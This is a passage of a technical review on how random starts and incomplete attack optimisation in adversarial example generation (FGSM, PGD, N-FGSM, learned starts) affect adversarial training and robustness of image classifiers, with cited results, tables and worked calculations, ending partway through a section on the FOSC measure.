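# How noise in generating adversarial examples affects adversarial training and generalisation

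## How training perturbations are made and where their noise comes from

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but makes a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Tian, 2025) reproduces the best-known case. A network correctly labels a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence, but after a barely visible change to the pixels, it labels the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

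Adversarial training is the most common defence. The training program perturbs each image so as to raise the network's loss (the number that measures how wrong its prediction is), and then adjusts the network's weights to bring the loss on the perturbed image back down. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work uses, a min-max problem:

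$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an input from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ for its correct label, $L$ for the loss (usually cross-entropy) and $\delta$ for the perturbation. Each coordinate of $\delta$ changes one colour value of one pixel, and the condition under the max keeps that change between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, $\varepsilon$ is often 8/255 of the pixel range. In practice an average over the training set replaces the expectation.

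The minimisation over $\theta$ is ordinary training. The hard part is the inner maximisation, the search for the worst allowed $\delta$ for each image. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that finding it exactly is NP-hard. Training therefore uses an approximate $\delta$ and updates the weights as though it were the true maximiser. Danskin's theorem justifies that update if the loss is smooth and $\delta$ is a maximiser. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks meet neither condition, but they justify the method by experiment, because the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training. Any accidental feature of the $\delta$ found by the search therefore directly affects the weight update.

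### FGSM and PGD

The simplest search takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss near $x$ as a linear function of the input. For a linear function the best perturbation is obvious: push every coordinate to its limit, in whichever direction raises the loss. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

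This answer is exact for logistic regression, but for a deep network it is guaranteed only if the gradient is constant throughout the allowed region.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (It is really ascent, since the loss goes up.) It begins at a random point $\delta^{(0)}$, uniform on $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$ in every coordinate, and repeats

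$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta^{(t)},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each coordinate moves at a time. Because only the sign of the gradient enters, every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\alpha$, whether the loss is steep or nearly flat in that direction. The number of steps $K$ limits the total journey to $K\alpha$, and it also sets the price: $K$-step training typically takes about $K$ times as long as ordinary training. Projection brings the perturbation back into the allowed region after each step, which for this region just means clipping each coordinate to $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$. (Implementations also keep the pixel values themselves valid, a detail that the rest of this discussion ignores.)

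Mądry and colleagues began the search for each image from a new random starting point in every epoch, or pass through the training data. They therefore saw no benefit in restarting the search several times per batch. Their CIFAR-10 recipe used 7 steps of 2/255 at radius 8/255. Rice, Wong and Kolter used 10 steps of the same size in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020).

The cost of PGD sent people back to single-step attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, kept PGD's random start but followed it with a single step of 10/255 and a clip. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, wrote the single-step family as one formula:

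$$\delta=\psi\big(\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y))\big)$$

This is the method of Wong and colleagues when $\eta$ is uniform on $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$ in each coordinate and $\psi$ is the clipping operation. It is plain FGSM when $\eta=0$, $\alpha=\varepsilon$ and there is no clipping.

### The random start and the unfinished search

Running PGD twice on the same image, label and weights with different random seeds generally produces two different perturbations, because the search starts from a different random point each time. Keeping the seed but replacing the usual ten steps with a much longer and more careful search will probably also change the perturbation, because the ten-step search stops early. "Generation noise" is a convenient name for both effects together, though not a standard term in the literature.

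"Noise" is a loose word for the second effect. Plain FGSM involves no random draw, so the same weights and image always give the same perturbation. The gap between its $\delta$ and the true maximiser is therefore a repeatable error. A network can learn to exploit a repeatable error but not a fresh random draw, so it helps to distinguish the two sources.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image, using 100,000 starts for some images, and ran each search until the loss levelled off. The final losses were close together, but the final perturbations were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. A longer search therefore brings the runs to similar losses but not to similar perturbations, so the random start still determines which of many nearly equivalent maxima the network trains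 on.

An attack's loss can level off while higher losses are still reachable. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes, and the loss tended to plateau at a suboptimal value whatever the step size. A variant that halves the step size when progress stalls, then resumes from the best point so far, reached a higher loss on every model in that comparison.

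### One coordinate, worked through

A single coordinate is enough to show how much of the random start remains in the final perturbation. We measure in units of 1/255, so $\varepsilon=8$ and the allowed interval runs from −8 to 8. We assume that the gradient sign is positive at every step, wherever the search begins; a negative sign gives the mirror image. For a start $u$ drawn uniformly from the interval, we can then calculate the following.

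| Attack | Position before clipping* | Share that stops short of 8 | Where those coordinates end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 8 | 0% | – |
| Random start, one step of 8 | 0 to 16 | 50% | 0 to 8 |
| Random start, one step of 10 | 2 to 18 | 37.5% | 2 to 8 |
| Random start, one step of 16 | 8 to 24 | 0% | – |
| PGD, 7 steps of 2 | 6 to 22 | 12.5% | 6 to 8 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 2 | 12 to 28 | 0% | – |

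*For PGD, this is the position the coordinate would reach if clipping happened only at the end. If the gradient's sign for that coordinate stays constant, clipping after every step gives the same result.

With a step of 10, the coordinate lands at $u+10$, which is below 8 whenever $u$ is below −2. This happens for 6 of the 16 units in the interval, or 37.5% of the time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so on this simple model about 1,150 of them end at a value that still depends on the random start. The others end at the limit, where FGSM would have put them.

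Clipping also eats into the gradient step. The nominal step is 10, but the average coordinate moves by only 6.875, because a coordinate that starts near the top has little room left. de Jorge and colleagues measured this on real networks: clipping reduced the effective size of the FGSM step, which left the perturbation closer to pure random noise. The perturbation is smaller overall, too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion derived its root-mean-square size per coordinate,

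$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2-\tfrac{1}{6\varepsilon}\alpha^3}$$

which for $\varepsilon=8$ and $\alpha=10$ comes to about 7.1, against 8 for plain FGSM. A random start therefore changes two things at once, the variety of the perturbations and their size, and any experiment that adds or removes one has to separate the two.

Ten PGD steps of 2 cover 20 units, more than the 16-unit width of the interval, so if the sign stayed constant, every coordinate would reach the limit regardless of where it started. How much the starting point still matters after ten steps therefore depends on sign changes during the search. The 7-step recipe covers only 14 units, so even with a constant sign, a coordinate that starts below −6 would stop just short of the upper limit.

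Suppose a coordinate starts at −3.3, rises for four steps of 2 to 4.7, and then alternates down and up for the remaining six, ending at 4.7. If it had started at −2.9 with the same signs, it would have ended at 5.1. As long as a coordinate never touches the limit, its final value is its start plus or minus an even number. Once it touches the limit, its final value no longer depends directly on its start and can only be even. For example, if it is at the limit of 8 and the sign flips at the last step, it ends at 6. Its start can't be inferred from that value, but the flip shows that the search had not settled.

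The start can also affect the perturbation indirectly. The gradient in one coordinate depends on all the others, so the start can influence which signs flip and when, even for coordinates that end at the limit. We can't determine how much this matters in real networks from arithmetic on a single coordinate.

### Noise of other kinds

This literature also uses "noise" for several other things, such as label noise, which is in the label $y$ rather than the perturbation $\delta$. Tian describes a form of label noise that arises in adversarial training itself, because the original label may no longer describe the image perfectly after a perturbation. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) studies the extreme case of training on random labels. Either kind of label noise could exist even if the inner search were exact and had no random start.

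People also add noise on purpose, to the inputs or to the weights. In an early test, Goodfellow and colleagues found that random input noise alone was a poor substitute for an attack. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and attacked them with FGSM. Adversarial training reduced the error on the attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with a random $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ on each pixel gave an error of 86.2%, and training with uniform noise gave 90.4%. They argue that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so it rarely moves the input in a direction that increases the loss. If random starts help adversarial training, it is probably not because random noise alone makes a network robust.

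Some methods still add deliberate noise alongside attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests regularisers built on uniform and Gaussian noise, with a noise level chosen by the experimenter. The N-FGSM method of de Jorge and colleagues is a borderline case. It draws noise from a range usually twice as wide as the perturbation radius, then takes an FGSM step from the noisy image without clipping. They regard the noise as data augmentation, separate from the attack, but it is added at the same point as a random start.

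Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, also has sampling noise, because each weight update uses a small random sample of the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues repeated one adversarial training run five times with different seeds for the choice of examples, the initial weights and the dropout masks (dropout switches off random units during training). Four runs ended at 0.77% clean test error and one at 0.83%. Plain FGSM has no randomness, so none of those seeds controlled the attack directly. A different order of examples still changes later perturbations, because it changes the weights that the attack works against. Holding the weights fixed, as in the two-seed comparison above, removes that influence.

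### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack has perturbed them, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the radius. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At radius 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

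An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. Wong and colleagues computed the exact robust accuracy at a small radius, which is possible for small MNIST networks. A network that scored 97.53% under PGD had a true robust accuracy of 96.8%. This gap is small, but it can be very large for a network trained against a weak attack, since the network may have learned to resist only that attack.

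During single-step training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly collapse, even on the training images, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In a run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked, the collapse came around epoch 23. Test accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while test accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so the network would have seemed twice as robust to anyone who tested it only with FGSM.

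So single-step training needs a multi-step test. A common choice is PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, where an image counts as correctly classified only if all ten attempts fail. (The random start plays a different part in testing, where more variety among the runs simply makes the attack stronger.)

Even PGD can overestimate a network's robustness. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero in the computer's arithmetic, leaving PGD without a direction to move in. Croce and Hein showed this by dividing one network's raw class scores by a constant, which left its predictions unchanged but made the same PGD attack far more effective. To address the problem, they built AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD with two other kinds of attack. Both PGD versions set their step size automatically, and one uses a loss that is unaffected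 by the scale of the scores. One of the other two attacks uses no gradients. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

Robust overfitting develops more slowly, and a stronger attack on the training data does not reveal it. Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD and found that robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the network kept improving on the perturbed training images. Clean accuracy meanwhile rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%. The network's robustness on the training images failed to carry over to new ones. Because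 the test attack was the same kind as the training attack, the network had not only learned to beat a weak attack. Robust overfitting can also occur in single-step training. When Rice and colleagues cut the FGSM step to 7/255, catastrophic overfitting did not occur, but robust test accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

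## Training runs that vary the random start

By 2020 researchers had largely dismissed FGSM training as ineffective, because the networks it produced usually failed against multi-step attacks. Wong and colleagues traced much of the failure to the attack's starting point. They compared plain FGSM training with free adversarial training, a method that takes little computation and did produce robust networks. Free training passes each batch of images through the network several times and starts each attack from the perturbation left by the previous pass, even when that pass used a different batch. A perturbation computed for one batch is of no obvious use on another, so Wong and colleagues guessed that the benefit came simply from starting from a nonzero perturbation.

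A PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, was trained on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 and tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. With a single step of 8/255, robust accuracy was 0.00% from a zero start, 42.37% from the previous batch's perturbation, and 44.01% from a uniform random start. Clean accuracy stayed between 85.18% and 86.02% in all three. Lengthening the step to 10/255 from the random start raised robust accuracy to 46.06% and lowered clean accuracy to 83.81%. Training with 7-step PGD and the same speed-ups reached 50.69% robust and 82.46% clean accuracy, but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

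Their table gives one figure per method, with no spread across seeds, but others have reproduced the main contrast. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used five seeds and got 0.02% without a random start and 45.10% with one. De Jorge and colleagues used three seeds and got 0.0% and 46.08%, respectively.

Wong and colleagues suggested that training perturbations need to span the whole allowed region. With plain FGSM, the network never trains on intermediate changes such as 3/255. The same idea could explain why Tramèr and colleagues found no benefit from a random start in 2017, since their version left every coordinate either unchanged or at the limit. It also fits a run in which Wong and colleagues kept the random start but lengthened the step to 16/255, which is enough to carry every coordinate to the limit. Robust accuracy fell back to 0.00%. But the longer step also restores the perturbation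 to its full size, so this run can't show whether the missing intermediate values or the extra size caused the collapse.

### Larger radii and longer training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained the same kind of network at every perturbation radius from 1/255 to 16/255. FGSM training without a random start worked up to 6/255. With a random start, it worked up to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. At 16/255, all five random-start runs ended with 0.00% robust accuracy, while 10-step PGD training reached 33.24%.

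Stopping a run just before the collapse preserves some of its robustness. With early stopping, random-start training reached 22.24% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 30.65% for 10-step PGD. These figures understate PGD's advantage, because PGD training did better when it ran to the end.

The safe range also depends on the data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, random-start training already collapsed at 8/255, with 0.00% robust accuracy compared with 52.08% for 10-step PGD training.

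Even at a radius where a random start seems to work, it may only postpone the collapse. In 30-epoch runs that de Jorge and colleagues tracked, plain FGSM had collapsed by epoch 16. Random-start training held until at least epoch 22, then collapsed by epoch 24. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs at 8/255, the radius at which Wong and colleagues had succeeded. Their random-start run collapsed after about epoch 70. When they switched to a cyclic learning rate, which rises and then falls during a much shorter run, the collapse did not occur and robust accuracy ended at 46.11%. (It would be wrong to measure the delay by comparing epoch 70 with the epoch-23 collapse of plain FGSM described earlier, because that network trained on a 30-epoch schedule.)

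### The corner test

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether perturbations need to fill the allowed region by training a network only on the region's corners, as FGSM training does. They ran 10-step PGD as usual, then moved each coordinate of the resulting perturbation to the limit with the same sign. With a limit of 8/255, for example, a coordinate at 4.8/255 would move to 8/255, and one at −1.6/255 would move to −8/255.

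On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, over five seeds, this corner-only training reached 50.64% robust accuracy and ordinary PGD training reached 50.48%. Plain FGSM ended at 0.00%. Corner-only training should have done clearly worse than ordinary PGD if a network had to see in-between values to become robust. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that diversity is not crucial, and that PGD succeeds because its repeated steps find a corner where the loss is high enough.

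Their multi-step attacks started at the clean image, so neither version had a random start. Training can therefore produce a robust network without in-between values or any random draw in the attack, provided the attack takes enough steps.

The test does not address variety in the perturbations' directions. With 3,072 coordinates, the allowed region has $2^{3072}$ corners, and PGD may pick different ones as the network changes. To measure this variety, de Jorge and colleagues collected the perturbations for each test image from several epochs and counted the independent directions needed to account for 90% of the variation. Before any network collapsed, PGD perturbations covered more directions than those of plain or random-start FGSM. Variety of direction might therefore still matter, although this measurement shows only that it accompanies successful training.

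### Lemma 1 and the shorter perturbation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead attribute the benefit of a random start to a shorter perturbation. The root-mean-square formula in the previous section comes from their Lemma 1, which covers a uniform random start and any step between 0 and $2\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the perturbation's average Euclidean length is at most $r\sqrt{d}$, where $r$ is the value of that formula and $d$ is the number of coordinates. The bound follows from Jensen's inequality, and in simulation it was nearly exact for inputs with many coordinates.

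The one-coordinate example shows where the formula comes from. With $\varepsilon=8$, a step of 10 and a positive gradient sign, the coordinate ends at $u+10$ or at 8, whichever is smaller. It reaches the limit with probability 10/16, which contributes $\tfrac{10}{16}\times 64=40$ to the mean square. Otherwise it ends somewhere between 2 and 8, which contributes

$$\frac{1}{16}\int_2^8 z^2\,dz=10.5$$

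The total is 50.5, and its square root is 7.11, about 11% below plain FGSM's 8. This calculation assumes that the gradient's sign in a coordinate doesn't depend on where that coordinate started, which seems reasonable with thousands of coordinates. With a step size of 16, the formula gives 8, the same as plain FGSM, and the random-start run of Wong and colleagues collapsed at that step size.

The length of a perturbation matters because FGSM treats the loss as linear. For a smooth function, the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance. Networks of this kind are not smooth, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the claim on 512 test images. They took perturbations with every coordinate at the limit and set some coordinates to zero, which shortened the perturbations without changing their largest coordinate. The linear approximation of the loss became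 more accurate as the perturbations got shorter, for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks.

If length is what counts, a shorter FGSM step should work as well as a random start. They tested this at 8/255 with early stopping and five seeds:

| Training attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step of 8/255 | 36.35% ± 1.74 |
| FGSM, step of 7/255 | 45.35% ± 0.48 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 45.60% ± 0.19 |

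The last two scores are indistinguishable, especially since each was measured on 1,000 test images. So at this radius, shortening the step gives the full benefit of a random start without any randomness. The drawback at larger radii is that the network is never trained on full-size perturbations, and it was less robust there than with PGD training.

### N-FGSM: stronger noise and no clipping

de Jorge and colleagues tried the opposite approach, making the perturbation longer. Because clipping eats into the gradient step, a larger random start leaves less room for the attack. N-FGSM avoids this by leaving the clipping out. For each training image, it does the following:

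1. Draw a noise value for every coordinate, uniformly from $[-k,k]$. The default is $k=2\varepsilon$.
2. Add the noise to the image.
3. Compute the loss gradient at the noisy image and move every coordinate by $\alpha$ along its sign. The default is $\alpha=\varepsilon$.
4. Update the weights on the result, without clipping it back towards the clean image.

This takes the same two forward and backward passes as ordinary FGSM training. In the one-coordinate example, the start lies between −16 and 16 and the step adds 8, so the coordinate ends between −8 and 24. Half the time it ends above the attack's limit of 8. A quarter of the time it ends below the clean value, even though the gradient step moves it upward.

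The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a PreAct ResNet-18, averaged over three seeds. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, both in per cent. Training and testing used the same radius.

| Radius (/255) | FGSM | Random start, step $1.25\varepsilon$ | N-FGSM | 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.6 / 79.4 | 92.1 / 78.6 | 91.5 / 79.4 | 91.3 / 79.5 |
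| 4 | 88.8 / 67.1 | 89.7 / 66.1 | 88.4 / 67.1 | 88.3 / 68.3 |
| 6 | 85.6 / 56.3 | 87.0 / 54.9 | 84.7 / 56.6 | 84.8 / 58.9 |
| 8 | 86.4 / 0.0 | 84.1 / 46.1 | 80.6 / 48.1 | 80.7 / 51.3 |
| 10 | 82.1 / 0.0 | 85.2 / 0.0 | 76.0 / 41.6 | 76.1 / 45.0 |
| 12 | 80.6 / 0.0 | 65.2 / 0.0 | 71.5 / 36.4 | 71.2 / 39.9 |
| 14 | 76.0 / 0.0 | 43.6 / 0.0 | 67.1 / 32.1 | 66.7 / 36.0 |
| 16 | 77.1 / 0.0 | 76.7 / 0.0 | 63.2 / 27.7 | 62.1 / 32.2 |

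N-FGSM did not collapse in any of these runs. Its clean accuracy stayed within about a point of PGD training's, but its robust accuracy was 3.2 points lower at 8/255 and 4.6 points lower at 16/255. Testing with AutoAttack gave lower scores, as usual (44.4% at 8/255 and 19.0% at 16/255), but revealed no hidden collapse.

Plain FGSM doesn't collapse at the radii in the top three rows, and N-FGSM's robust accuracy there is no better than plain FGSM's. The clipped random start is slightly worse on attacked images and slightly better on clean ones, as one would expect from a weaker training attack. In these experiments the noise seems to help only by preventing the collapse.

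N-FGSM needed some retuning in other settings. On a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, de Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise to $4\varepsilon$ for CIFAR-10 at 16/255. On SVHN, they had to shorten the step at 10/255 and 12/255. A longer training schedule on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 did not cause catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting still reduced robust accuracy from a peak of 48.5% to 36.6% by the end of training.

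### Separating the noise from the size

de Jorge and colleagues also varied the noise, the step and the clipping separately. The next table combines their runs with the earlier ones on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Noise and step are in units of 1/255, and the length is the root mean square per coordinate. Lemma 1 gives the length for clipped attacks. Without clipping, the corresponding formula is $\sqrt{k^2/3+\alpha^2}$.

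| Noise range | Step | Clipped | Length | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | – | 7.00 | 45.4%* | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| none | 8 | – | 8.00 | 0.0% | de Jorge and colleagues |
| ±8 | 8 | yes | 6.53 | 44.0% | Wong and colleagues |
| ±8 | 10 | yes | 7.11 | 46.1% | de Jorge and colleagues |
| ±8 | 16 | yes | 8.00 | 0.0% | Wong and colleagues |
| ±4 | 8 | no | 8.33 | 47.9% | de Jorge and colleagues |
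| ±16 | 8 | no | 12.22 | 48.1% | de Jorge and colleagues |
| ±4 | 10 | no | 10.26 | 0.0% | de Jorge and colleagues |
| ±8 | 10 | no | 11.02 | 49.7% | de Jorge and colleagues |
| ±16 | 10 | no | 13.61 | 49.8% | de Jorge and colleagues |

*With early stopping.

Shortening the perturbation is one way to avoid collapse at this radius, but it isn't the only way. In the first five rows, training collapsed at a length of 8 and succeeded at every shorter length, which fits the length explanation. The unclipped runs don't fit it. Adding noise of ±4 to a plain FGSM step of 8 makes the perturbation slightly longer, yet robust accuracy rises from 0.0% to 47.9%. With a step of 10, training still collapsed with noise of ±4, but doubling the noise prevented the collapse even though it made the perturbation longer still.

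The extra size alone does not seem to explain N-FGSM's success. When de Jorge and colleagues lengthened the plain FGSM step without adding noise, robust accuracy stayed at zero. Training also collapsed with a step of 12 and noise of ±8, so a longer step seems to need more noise. The shape of the noise made little difference. Under the default settings, Gaussian noise gave 48.3%, against 48.1% for uniform noise with the same standard deviation.

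The randomness in N-FGSM therefore has an effect that a change in perturbation size can't explain. For the original random start, however, a shorter deterministic step gave the same robust accuracy. The simplest explanation is that the original method worked because clipping weakened the attack, rather than because the start was random.

With noise of ±8 and a step of 10, removing the clipping raised robust accuracy from 46.1% to 49.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.1% to 77.3%. de Jorge and colleagues report that clipping does more harm as the noise grows, but at this noise level most of the difference looks like an ordinary trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Without clipping, a step of 6 gave 85.0% clean and 44.4% robust accuracy, and a step of 8 gave 81.6% and 48.2%. The clipped result lies close to the line between these two points. The clear benefit of N-FGSM is its reliability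 at 10/255 and above.

Results on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, are harder to interpret. At a radius of 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random-start training collapsed to 0.1% robust accuracy while plain FGSM reached 20.6%. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with 16.5% for the random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that repeating their runs over several seeds would have taken too much computation, and de Jorge and colleagues report no spread. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also changed the image size during training, as Wong and colleagues had done, while de Jorge and colleagues did not. At a radius this close to the point of collapse, a single run probably can't show which method is less likely to collapse.

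N-FGSM scored 17.1% on the same test, but it used a shorter attack step and a learning-rate schedule that happened to suit it, so its 0.6-point lead is little evidence that it is the better method. The two studies agree at 2/255 and 4/255, where no run collapsed and training with a random start scored slightly below plain FGSM.

### Starts from earlier batches and learned starts

Wong and colleagues also tried a non-random start, reusing the previous batch's perturbation, and the resulting 42.37% was within two points of their random start. This supports their view that a non-zero start matters more than its exact form. Free adversarial training reuses perturbations in the same way, and it avoided collapse at somewhat larger radii than random-start training. In the runs of de Jorge and colleagues, it still had 39.9% robust accuracy at 10/255, where random-start training had collapsed. Its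 results varied widely between seeds at 12/255, and it collapsed at 14/255. Free training also repeats each batch and updates the weights during the attack, so its results can't be attributed to the start alone.

Jia and colleagues trained a second network, a three-layer generator, to choose the start. It takes the clean image and the sign of the loss gradient at that image, and outputs a start within the allowed region. The attack then takes one ordinary FGSM step from that start and clips the result. The generator is trained to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier is trained to lower it, with one generator update for every 20 classifier updates. The only randomness in this attack comes from how the two networks are set up and trained.

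They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs at 8/255. These are the results at the end of training:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, one step | 83.8% | 0.02% | 0.0% | 51 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 86.6% | 46.5% | 44.1% | 77 |
| PGD, 4 steps | 86.6% | 46.9% | 44.6% | 119 |
| Learned start, one step | 85.3% | 51.8% | 47.9% | 83 |
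| PGD, 10 steps | 82.7% | 52.3% | 48.9% | 265 |

The learned start nearly matched 10-step PGD in less than a third of the time. It also beat the random-start network's best result, 41.3% under 50-step PGD, which came before the collapse. However, the collapse accounts for much of the gap between the two methods. With the cyclic learning rate, the learned start ended at 50.3% and the random start at 46.1%.

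The learned start is naturally compared with 2-step PGD, because it also computes two gradients per image, one for the generator and one for the final step. Training with it gave accuracy 3.8 points higher under AutoAttack and 1.4 points lower on clean images. Jia and colleagues attribute the robustness gain to the greater diversity of its perturbations. The generator is trained to raise the loss, however, so the gain may come from a stronger attack, and their comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

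They also tried giving the generator less information. With only the image as input, training still collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack ended at 0.0%. With only the gradient signs, the classifier reached 44.3%, almost the same as 2-step PGD. A learned start that differs from image to image was therefore not enough to prevent collapse. The gradient information prevented it, and adding the image raised accuracy by another 3.6 points. Each result is a single figure without a spread across seeds, so only the larger differences deserve much weight.

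### Random starts in multi-step training

PGD training traditionally uses a random start, but there is little evidence that it needs one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared three versions of 2-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, using five seeds each. Starting at the clean image and taking two steps of 4/255 gave 48.43% robust accuracy. A random start with the same steps gave 45.06%. With the steps doubled to 8/255, the random-start version reached 48.07%, which is within the seed-to-seed variation of the clean-start result.

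The one-coordinate example suggests that the middle version loses accuracy because its attack is weaker. If the gradient keeps the same sign, two steps of 4 move a coordinate from zero exactly to the limit of 8. From a random start, the same two steps leave half of the coordinates short of the limit, and the root-mean-square length falls to 6.53. Two steps of 8 reach the limit from any start, and with these longer steps the random start neither helps nor harms accuracy.

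Based on this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion started all their other multi-step attacks at the clean image. These included their 2-step runs at 16/255, some of which collapsed, leaving an average robust accuracy of 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points across seeds. It is unknown whether a random start would have made those runs more reliable. Their direct comparison used a 30-epoch schedule, too short to show whether random starts affect the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues saw in much longer training.

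## Training runs that vary how far the attack is optimised

Generation noise also arises when the attack stops before it has fully optimised the adversarial example. Researchers have varied how far the attack is optimised by changing the number of steps, the step size or the stopping rule. Weaker training attacks usually give higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, as 2-step PGD did compared with 10-step PGD in runs by Jia and colleagues.

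Such a comparison can't show what made the difference, because taking fewer steps changes three things at once. The one-coordinate example makes two of them visible. It assumes a limit of 8, a random start, steps of 2 and a constant gradient sign:

| Steps | Share of coordinates short of the limit | Root-mean-square length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 8.00 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 7.88 |
| 4 | 50% | 6.53 |
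| 2 | 75% | 5.29 |

When the attack takes fewer steps, the perturbation is shorter, more of it depends on where the search began, and it usually reaches a lower loss.

### More steps and different step sizes

Once the search has enough steps to cross the allowed region, further steps add little. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports very similar final robustness for CIFAR-10 networks trained with between 10 and 40 steps of ε/6. The one-coordinate example suggests why, since ten steps of ε/6 leave only a sixth of the coordinates short of the limit and twelve leave none. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a similar plateau, with about 5 smaller steps in the training attack working as well as 30 still smaller ones.

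Step size made more difference. Wang and colleagues varied it from ε to ε/8. Robustness was best with ε/2 or ε/4 and worst with ε/8, but they give the number of steps as 20 in one passage and 10 in another. Twenty steps of ε/8 are enough to cross the whole region. Ten would leave 37.5% of the coordinates short of the boundary and give the perturbations a root-mean-square length of 7.11, so the network trained with ε/8 may have been the least robust because its training perturbations were shorter.

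In both experiments, the training perturbations from the last epoch had almost the same distribution of losses at every setting, even where robustness differed. Loss was therefore a poor measure of how well the search had worked, and Wang and colleagues proposed another.

### The first-order stationary condition

Their measure estimates how much loss the search still has left to gain. It takes the gradient at the current perturbed image, treats the loss as linear from there on, and finds the largest further increase available inside the allowed region. For the ℓ∞ limit, where every coordinate must stay between −ε and ε, the answer has a simple form:

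$$c(\delta)=\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle\delta'-\delta,\,g\rangle=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle\delta,g\rangle,\qquad g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Here $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. The first term is the linear gain from pushing every coordinate to its best limit, and the second is the part of that gain already achieved by the current perturbation. Wang and colleagues call $c$ the first-order stationary condition (FOSC); "the gap" is a shorter name for it.

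Suppose an input has two coordinates, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2), a perturbation of (8, −3) and ε = 8. The first term is 8 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 5.6 and the second is 8 × 0.5 + (−3) × (−0.2) = 4.6, so the gap is 1.0. The whole gap comes from the second coordinate, which could still move 5 units, from −3 to −8, and raise the loss by 0.2 per unit. The first coordinate is already at the limit that increases the loss most.

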